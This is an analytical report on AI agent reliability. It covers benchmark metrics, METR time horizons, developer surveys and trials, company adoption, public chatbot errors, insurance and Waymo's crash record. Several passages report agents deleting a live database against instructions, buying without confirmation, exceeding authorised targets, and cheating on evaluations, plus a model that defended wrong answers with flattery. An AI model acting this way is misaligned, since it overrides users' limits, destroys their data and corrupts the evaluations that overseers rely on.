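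- Consistency is whether repeated runs turn out the same way. For one task, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and the final figure is the average over all tasks. The researchers also compared the actions the agent took and the resources it used.
- Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, with a maximum of 1.
- Predictability is how well the agent's confidence matches its results. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
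- Safety is 1 minus the probability that the agent breaks a rule multiplied by the average severity of its violations. A language model judges the violations, and severity runs from 0.25 for a minor one to 1 for a serious one.

The table shows what the consistency formula gives for a single task if the runs are independent.

| Chance of success per run | At least one success in five | Five successes in five | Outcome consistency |
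|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0 |
| 80% | 99.97% | 32.8% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59.0% | 0.64 |
| 99% | almost 100% | 95.1% | 0.96 |

An agent with a 90% chance of handling a request correctly will almost certainly succeed at least once in five runs, so a demonstration that shows only the best attempt will look flawless. A company that needs all five runs to be correct will see at least one failure about 40% of the time.

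An agent that always fails also scores 1 for consistency, so a high score does not mean that an agent performs well. The measure is most useful for comparing agents with equal success rates. For example, an agent that always completes the same 60% of its tasks scores 1, while one with a 60% chance of completing each task scores 0.04.

Using only five runs also inflates an erratic agent's score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a true score of 0, but would average about 0.2 over five runs because some tasks would have the same result four or five times by luck. The 90% agent would average about 0.71, compared with a true score of 0.64.

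### What improved in two years and what did not

Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy improved rapidly. The reliability gain was moderate on tau-bench and barely visible on GAIA, but the separate measures of reliability changed very differently from one another.

Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, clearly improved, and Anthropic's Claude models did particularly well. The newest models also broke rules much less often. Charging or refunding the wrong amount remained the most common violation.

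Outcome consistency stayed low, and the newest models did not reliably improve it across both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Most agents handled tool failures and changes in data format well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning.

Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures, also improved unevenly. It generally improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a reviewer decide which results to check.

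The overall score probably makes progress look slower than many users would judge it. It excludes safety, one of the areas that improved most, because averaging could hide rare disasters, and it includes robustness to tool failures and format changes, where most models already score too high to improve much. A ninth of the weight goes to whether the agent takes similar actions each time, and another ninth to whether it uses similar resources. An auditor may care how an agent completes a task, but a customer who gets the right refund probably doesn't. Outcome consistency, which most users would recognise as reliability, also gets only a ninth.

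Readers found a mistake in how an earlier preprint calculated outcome consistency. The researchers corrected it, but consistency figures and trends quoted from that version may be wrong. The faulty tau-bench tasks had also distorted results. If the answer key wrongly rejects a correct solution, an agent that was right to be confident appears overconfident. Calibration improved markedly once the researchers removed those tasks.

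Two benchmarks cover only a small part of what people ask agents to do, and the researchers ran each benchmark with just one set of agent software. Their finding that consistency lags behind accuracy is credible for these tests, but it doesn't show how large the gap is elsewhere.

### How long a task an agent can complete

A success rate on a fixed set of tasks also doesn't show growth in what agents can attempt. METR measures this with the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The 50% horizon is the human completion time at which the agent's estimated chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter time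 at which it is 80%. Both describe the difficulty of the work, not how long the agent runs.

| Model | Date of METR's estimate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

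The 50% horizon therefore grew at least sevenfold in the nine months after GPT-5. The 80% horizon is much shorter. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). METR reports that the two horizons have followed very similar trends, so the tasks that agents complete fairly dependably have also been getting longer. If the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons still held, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would correspond to an 80% horizon of about three hours.

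The simple step model can also be checked against those two GPT-5 figures. If an agent had the same small chance of failing in every minute of work, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes, but GPT-5's was only 25 minutes. A task's difficulty evidently depends on more than its length, and an agent can fail some short tasks while completing much longer ones.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, though that is closer to what a business would want before letting an agent work unsupervised. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short and almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 99% success at any task length. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute. This is only a rough estimate, but it shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

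The most recent estimates are the least certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. The trend is more certain than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

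Equal proportional increases in task length are not equally difficult for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Advancing from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than advancing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), its update of 20 November, covers both tasks a computer can mark and tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs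 useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Success rates on real work

Tasks at work are usually messier than METR's, which come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how agents perform in the company's own research. Working without human help, they completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Managers who knew only the average would therefore trust the agents too much with complex code and too little with checks.

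Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark trends greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. An estimate inferred from models' general test scores put the best 80% horizon at 26.7 hours by September 2026. OpenAI's figure for its internal work was about 12 minutes and Google's was about 9, so the estimate was 133 and 177 times as long. Part of the gap arises from comparing the best model anywhere with the ones these companies were using. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

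Even the smaller ratios are a strong reason not to base staffing plans on a benchmark chart. Agents could still be useful for longer work, because 80% success without help is a demanding standard when a colleague can step in partway through. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Success rates also generally rose between January and July.

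How much unreliability a user can accept depends largely on how much supervision the agent gets. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite their faults because programmers review their output. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant, but few companies could let it answer customers unsupervised.

### Whether enough capability brings reliability with it

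Two models with the same accuracy can differ in whether a user can tell in advance which tasks they will fail, which is a reason to measure reliability separately. One objection is that reliability will follow from accuracy, since a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this at 100% accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it, and they expect that to remain true because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

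The reply is right about today's agents, but it understates how reliable agents can become without being perfect. In the earlier table, raising the chance of success from 90% to 99% raises the chance of five successes in a row from 59% to 95%. Researchers also move on to harder tests, while an airline's refunds stay much the same from one year to the next. A better model may therefore process those refunds dependably even if its consistency on the latest benchmark is no higher than its predecessor's.

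The accuracy an agent needs depends on the job. In a blog post on the first preprint, *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that unsupervised agents in high-stakes work need between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a concern. By the break-even rule, 99.9% is the minimum when a wrong action does 999 times as much harm as a right one does good. That ratio could apply in an industrial plant, but a 99.9% minimum is far too strict for sorting email.

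The same post predicts that raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as raising it from 90% to 99%, and METR's figures can be used to estimate roughly how long each stage might take. On a curve that fits GPT-5's two horizons, the horizon must double a little over four times to cut failures on a task of fixed length to a tenth. Newsroom America gives the doubling time as four months, while Cotra estimates slightly less than two doublings a year from 2019 to 2025. Each stage would then take between about a year and a half and a little over two years, and probably longer on messy work, where success depends less on length. On these assumptions, a company whose agent now succeeds 90% of the time could reach 99.9% in three to five years. That pace does not justify removing supervision today, but it is a strong reason not to treat the present failure rate as permanent.

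### Mistakes and disobedience

The best-known agent failures are errors in different senses. In 2025 Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. That year, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, bought something without the required confirmation from the user. In July 2026 OpenAI found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI shut down the service on which it trained models and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks.

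A mistake is a failed attempt to do what the user asked, such as refunding the wrong amount. Disobedience is doing something the user or developer has ruled out, whether or not the task succeeds. An error rate in the ordinary sense should include only mistakes. If an agent skips an identity check and then changes the right customer's booking, the run still counts as a success because the agent completed its task. It can be hard for an observer to tell disobedience from a mistake, because an agent may have misread the instruction it broke. The safety score in the Princeton study combines the two, counting both wrong refunds and skipped identity checks as violations.

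Cheating can make an agent look more capable. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. The model's 50% horizon was about 11.3 hours if the cheating runs were counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they were counted as successes, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

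Mistakes and ignored limits call for different precautions. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes, and a reviewer can catch some of the rest. An agent that ignores limits may do more damage as it becomes more capable, so the user's main protection is to restrict what it can access. Withholding permission to delete a database, for example, prevents the agent from deleting it regardless of its error rate.

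Disobedience can fall from one model to the next, however. OpenAI used an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the basis for a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but the company already knew to look for this behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence about forms of overstepping that nobody has yet seen.

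## Software developers and companies as buyers

The behaviour of programmers and companies is a better test of whether mistakes put people off AI than that of free chatbot users, who can easily dismiss a wrong answer. Programmers and companies pay for subscriptions, staff time and occasionally compensation. Programmers are also unusually well placed to spot mistakes, because they can run the code and see whether it works.

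### Use and trust among programmers

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023. The table gives percentages of respondents.

| Survey | Use AI tools | Favourable view of them | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44 | 77 | 42 | 27 |
| 2024 | 62 | 72 | 43 | 31 |
| 2025 | 79 | 60 | 33 | 46 |
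| 2026 | question changed | 62 | question changed | question changed |

The usage figures come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Trust was flat in the first year, when Prosus' *New data from Stack Overflow shows widening gap* (2024) highlighted how far it lagged behind use. It dropped sharply in the second year. Published figures for trust in 2025 range from 29% to 33%, all well below the previous year's level.

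Distrust among developers rose by 15 points between 2024 and 2025, while models were getting much better at coding tests. The rise in distrust is therefore poor evidence that the tools got worse. The people who started using AI in 2025 may have been more reluctant than the early enthusiasts, or programmers may have begun giving it harder work. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations.

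In 2025, 66% of respondents complained of AI answers that were "almost right", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took longer, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Code that is almost right may run without an error message. A payroll program that works in every month except February of a leap year will pass a casual test, and somebody may spend a day fixing it years later.

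For 2026, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". Most of that increase probably comes from the new wording. The earlier surveys asked how far people trusted AI's accuracy, while the new one let them choose the conditions under which they trust it:

- 48% trust it when they can easily verify the output
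- 16% trust it only for low-risk tasks
- 16% trust it for many tasks, but not for important decisions
- 7% trust it for important decisions too
- 12% do not trust it for most tasks

A programmer who ticked "distrust" in 2025 could tick the first of these answers in 2026 without having changed their mind. The question about general attitudes is easier to compare between the two years. Favourable views rose from 60% to 62%, and unfavourable ones from 20% to about 21%. Opinion has stopped falling but is still far below its 2023 level.

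Most programmers deal with the errors by limiting where they use AI. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents use them every day. Respondents who develop with AI mostly use it to generate code in areas they already know (67%) or to debug (61%), and only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reports that people still check code by hand before it goes live. This fits the break-even rule, since mistakes are easier to spot in familiar code and failures do more damage on live systems.

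Prashanth Chandrasekar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, argues in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI* that the gap between adoption and confidence affects how quickly AI can spread. Stack Overflow's own surveys don't support this very well, since use rose fastest while trust was flat or falling. The company also has a commercial interest in the argument, because chatbots have taken many of its visitors and it now sells its human-written answers to AI developers as trustworthy data.

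The sample may also make programmers look more sceptical than they are. Our World in Data points out that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey, and programmers who trust chatbots enough to have stopped visiting are presumably less likely to answer it.

### METR's trials of programming with AI

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, ran a randomised trial between February and June 2025 to test whether correcting AI's errors uses up the time it saves, which surveys can't show. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks, most of them an hour or two long, from the open-source projects they worked on. METR then chose at random, task by task, whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

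The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 40%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. At these averages, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 with it, but the developer would believe it would have taken about 149 without AI.

The slowdown was an early result from an unusual group. These developers had worked on their projects for about five years on average, so they often knew the answer before the AI had finished writing it. The trial is weak evidence about newcomers to a project, and weaker still about the tools of late 2026. The mistaken belief is the more lasting finding, because most evidence on AI and productivity consists of people's own estimates.

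METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. It thinks this probably made the time saving look smaller than it was.

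Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% of the total time. If the developer won't risk having to do those five without AI and submits only the others to the trial, the trial will show no saving.

METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase, in a passage reproduced in *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates an average speed-up of 6% across the sample and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. Developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would be useful,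 even though the first group badly misjudged its overall effect.

Some programmers now turn down paid work if they have to do it without AI, which is evidence against the idea that its errors drive them away. But their preference doesn't prove that AI makes them faster, since the first group was so wrong about its own speed.

Even if AI speeds up one programmer, it may not speed up the whole team. *93% of developers use AI coding tools* describes findings from DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, that link AI adoption to teams releasing more software and to greater instability, meaning more releases that fail or need urgent repair. AI writing code faster than people can review it would explain this, though the link could have other causes.

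### Adoption without much effect on profit

Companies worry about errors. In a 2025 survey by McKinsey, a consultancy, and Stanford HAI's AI Index, 74% of respondents considered inaccuracy a relevant risk, up from 60% a year earlier. No risk scored higher, although cybersecurity was close at 72%. The share working to reduce inaccuracy rose from 55% to 71%. Only 8% of organisations reported an AI incident that had caused harm, the same as in 2024.

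These worries have not stopped companies adopting AI. The US Census Bureau asks a very large sample of businesses whether they have used it in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The bureau then widened the question from producing goods and services to any business function, which immediately raised the figure to about 18%. By December 2026 it was 25.0%, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share therefore rose by about 6 points under the old question and about 7 under the new one.

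Lichtenberg also reports that adoption is 2.3 points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier. If companies had been trying AI and giving up because of its mistakes, adoption would more likely have fallen short of their predictions. Some businesses may still have stopped using AI while others started, which the total would not show.

McKinsey's survey found much higher adoption. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report in *The state of AI in 2026* that nearly nine in ten respondents worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one function. The two surveys cover different populations, as the Census sample includes many very small businesses, while more than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for companies with revenues of at least $1 billion. Neither figure shows how much a company uses AI.

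The effect on profit has been much smaller. Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same as in 2025, although the share whose organisations were scaling it up rose from 38% to 44%. The 37% figure doesn't measure the size of the gains, so it could stay flat even if they grew. But the share reporting gains worth at least 5% of operating profit was also flat, at about 6%.

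Errors may be one reason for the weak returns, but the survey suggests others. A fifth of respondents said running costs had limited their use of AI. Many companies also add AI to an existing process without changing the steps around it. Nearly three-quarters of the firms with large gains had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the rest. However, that comparison rests on just 92 respondents, the gains may have encouraged the redesign instead of resulting from it, and McKinsey sells advice on redesigning companies.

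Time saved does not always become profit either. An employee who finishes a report an hour early may spend the hour on something the company cannot sell, and competition may force a firm to pass its savings on to customers. Eight in ten of McKinsey's respondents said AI had made them more productive. Some may be as mistaken as METR's developers were, but even if they are all right, profits could have hardly changed. The gains may also be concentrated. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports that output per worker is rising fast in a few American industries that use AI heavily.

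Risk seems to matter more when companies consider AI agents. When Stanford HAI asked about obstacles to using agents at full scale, 62% of respondents named security and risk concerns, 38% named technical limitations and 32% named unclear business value. Security and risk include leaks and attacks as well as mistakes, so the 62% figure does not measure concern about mistakes alone. Gartner, a research firm, forecast in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027. PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* lists the reasons as rising costs, unclear value and inadequate risk controls.

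The share of large companies scaling up agents still rose from 27% to 40% between 2025 and 2026, while the share of smaller companies stayed at 22%. Almost a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because coding agents could build it in-house. A company that does this relies on AI-written code instead of a supplier's product, despite the complaints about code that is almost right. Most respondents also expected to spend more on AI in the coming year.

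### What public mistakes cost Google, Air Canada and Deloitte

In February 2023 Google announced its chatbot Bard with an advertisement in which Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken that picture in 2004. Reuters pointed out the error on 8 February, and shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, closed nearly 8% lower that day, reducing the company's market value by about $100 billion.

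The error probably explains only part of the fall. Microsoft had presented its own AI search engine the day before, and Google's event in Paris on the 8th disappointed investors. Microsoft's demonstration also contained mistakes, including wrong financial figures for the clothing company Gap, but Microsoft's shares did not drop in the same way when people noticed the mistakes. Investors seem to have taken Bard's error as a sign that Google was falling behind in AI. The loss to Alphabet's shareholders was mostly temporary, since the share price had recovered by May. Google opened Bard to the public in March and later renamed it Gemini.

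Air Canada's case involved far less money. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada refused the refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel. It told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said, and that the correct policy was on another page of the site.

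The tribunal rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, but it was an early warning to companies that they cannot pass the cost of a chatbot's mistakes to the customers who believe them. Ars Technica found no chatbot on the airline's site that week and inferred that Air Canada had switched it off. The conversation took place just before ChatGPT came out, so the chatbot was probably an older kind of program. The case is therefore better evidence about liability than about language models.

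In the third case, the customer was a government department. Deloitte Australia charged the federal employment department about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025, Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a GPT-4o model. The firm also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

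Deloitte repaid one instalment of the bill, and Australian taxpayers paid the rest. In the same week as the news of the refund, the firm announced that it would give Anthropic's Claude to about 470,000 employees worldwide. The refund was small compared with the labour costs such a firm hopes to save, so Deloitte had little financial reason to stop using AI. The damage to its reputation may have been larger, but nobody has published a figure for it.

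The penalties in these cases bear almost no relation to the harm the errors did. An error about telescopes that hurt nobody coincided with a $100 billion fall, while a false statement that cost a grieving customer hundreds of dollars led to a payment of C$812. The size of the penalty depended on who noticed the error and what else worried them. Headlines about such cases are therefore a bad guide to L in the break-even rule, the loss a buyer should expect from acting on a wrong answer.

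### Klarna's partial return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is often cited as a firm that tried AI and went back to human agents. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. Klarna compared this to the work of 700 full-time agents and expected the assistant to add $40 million to profit that year. It also reported a 25% drop in repeat enquiries, which suggests that the answers settled most customers' problems.

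In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was hiring human agents again so that customers could always reach a person. He said Klarna had given too much weight to cost, which led to "lower quality". He did not specifically blame false statements. Customers may want a person because a chatbot gives wrong answers, but also because it correctly answers a question they didn't ask or has no authority to make an exception.

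Klarna kept using the assistant. By November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. These are the company's own figures, and it had an obvious interest in reporting impressive ones, having listed its shares in New York that September. They still show that Klarna was expanding its use of AI while bringing back people for the cases the AI handled badly, so it is misleading to say that the company "reversed course".

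### The time it takes to correct AI's work

Damages and refunds are rare, but careful users spend time checking AI output every day. METR's first trial is one of the few studies that recorded this directly. From screen recordings, the researchers estimated that developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-assisted tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Checking accounts for only part of the slowdown. A task that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, and would still have taken about 108 if checking had taken no time. The rest of the extra time went on things like writing prompts, waiting for answers and trying suggestions that didn't work.

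Estimates for office work are higher but depend on people's memories. Workday, which sells personnel software, reported in January 2026 that for every ten hours AI saved employees, they lost nearly four to correcting and redoing its output, leaving a net saving of about six hours. A firm would be wrong to give up AI because of that rework, or to count all ten hours as savings.

When AI saves one person time, it is often someone else who loses time. Researchers from BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University surveyed 1,150 American office workers for the *Harvard Business Review* in 2025. About 40% had received "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful, in the previous month. Recipients said they spent nearly two hours dealing with each case. If one employee saves an hour by sending a careless report and a colleague spends two hours repairing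 it, the first can truthfully say in a survey that AI has made them more productive, even though the company has lost an hour. This could explain some of the gap between individual gains and company profits, though nobody has measured how much.

Asking the model to check itself is quicker but may not help. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged mistakes in a model's output. They often got more persuasive defences of the original answer, sometimes with flattery, instead of corrections.

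### Whether buyers choose models by error rate

There is little evidence that companies compare error rates before they buy. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in 2025 and found that performance mattered more than price when they changed models. Only 11% had switched suppliers in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Menlo has an interest in the finding about price because it is a large investor in Anthropic, whose models are expensive. "Performance" also covers everything from speed to success on difficult tasks, so the survey doesn't show how much errors mattered to buyers.

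Price clearly limits how much companies use AI. A fifth of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had cut back because of running costs, and the firms with the largest gains reported cost limits on coding agents about three times as often as others did. Those firms are evidently using the agents until the bill becomes a problem. There is no comparable survey of how many companies rejected a model because its answers were wrong too often, so these figures can't show that buyers care more about price than about errors.

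Buyers who care about error rates would struggle to find figures that apply to them, since published tests rarely resemble a company's own work. A firm that runs a pilot on its own documents learns how often the AI makes mistakes on them, but it has little reason to publish the result.

### Insurance against AI's mistakes

Insurers have to price the risk of these errors, and some would rather exclude it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time. If an insurer adopts such wording, the business it insures has to bear the cost of a case like Moffatt's.

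In 2025 the start-up Armilla and several insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays for losses when an AI tool performs worse than it did at the start, for example when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. If the chatbot's error rate stays at the 5% the insurer expected, the company still bears the losses from those errors. To get this kind of cover, a buyer must first establish the tool's error rate in its own use.

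Insurers worry most that many customers will suffer the same error at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a fault at an AI supplier that led to a thousand or ten thousand claims at once. Human advisers at different firms usually do not make the same mistake on the same day, but thousands of companies may use the same AI model. A low average error rate therefore does not protect an insurer from a very bad year.

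## Driverless cars and the comparison with human drivers

Driverless cars allow a better comparison between AI and human error rates than chatbots do. Nobody knows how many mistakes people would have made answering the questions put to chatbots last year, but police and regulators record crashes for both human drivers and machines, so anyone who knows the mileage can work out a rate for each. Driverless cars therefore offer a rare test of whether people come to trust an AI system once it makes fewer mistakes than the humans it replaces.

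Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the largest American operator of driverless taxis. Its service opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had reached 11 cities by 2026, according to Gizmodo.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo regularly publishes updated crash figures. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

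Those percentages imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 for human drivers, and 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58. Given chance variation in Waymo's counts, the 95% range for the reduction is roughly 79–85% for injury crashes and 85–99% for serious ones. Any error in the estimate for human drivers would add to that uncertainty.

Waymo's results have been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Waymo's researchers that found 80% fewer injury crashes over just 7.1 million miles. The company's previous figures, which ran to December 2025, also imply 3 serious crashes, so it recorded no more over the next 100 million miles. Some may still be missing, because Waymo classifies serious crashes from police reports, which it does not always get before it publishes.

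The table shows the main types of injury crash.

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97 |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82 |

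Almost half of Waymo's crashes are rear-end crashes, and the Waymo is usually the car in front. In the more severe rear-end crashes that Jang examined across several companies, other vehicles ran into driverless cars about eight times as often as driverless cars ran into them.

### Estimating how often human drivers would have crashed

Waymo calculates a human crash rate by dividing the crashes in state police records by the miles that passenger vehicles drove in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then adjusts this rate for where in each city its own cars drive. For example, if people crash twice per million miles in the suburbs and six times in the centre, and do half their driving in each, the city's average is 4 crashes per million miles. If Waymo does 80% of its driving in the centre and the rest in the suburbs, the fair comparison is with a human rate of 5.2.

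People also fail to report many crashes to the police, while driverless car companies must report even minor ones to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that never reach police records. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so it may understate its advantage on those measures.

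Differences in the estimated human crash rate also explain most of the variation in Waymo's results between cities. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles, but its own cars had similar rates in both, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. The estimated human rates were 6.71 and 2.49. The method doesn't adjust for time of day, although people crash more often late at night.

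### Objections to the figures

An obvious objection is that the company assessed its own safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, has checked the results independently. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. The uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between about 59% and 75%. Waymo also had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the company's own figure.

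The results by city were less consistent. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives crash rates 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. Of the three larger cities, San Francisco has the smallest reduction in the IIHS study but the largest in Waymo's injury figures. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police may explain the discrepancy. IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which no federal rule requires companies to disclose. Other operators don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

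Insurance claims provide another check, since the people making them have their own reasons to report a crash. Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, worked with Waymo on two studies of claims. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the larger study covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from newer vehicles.

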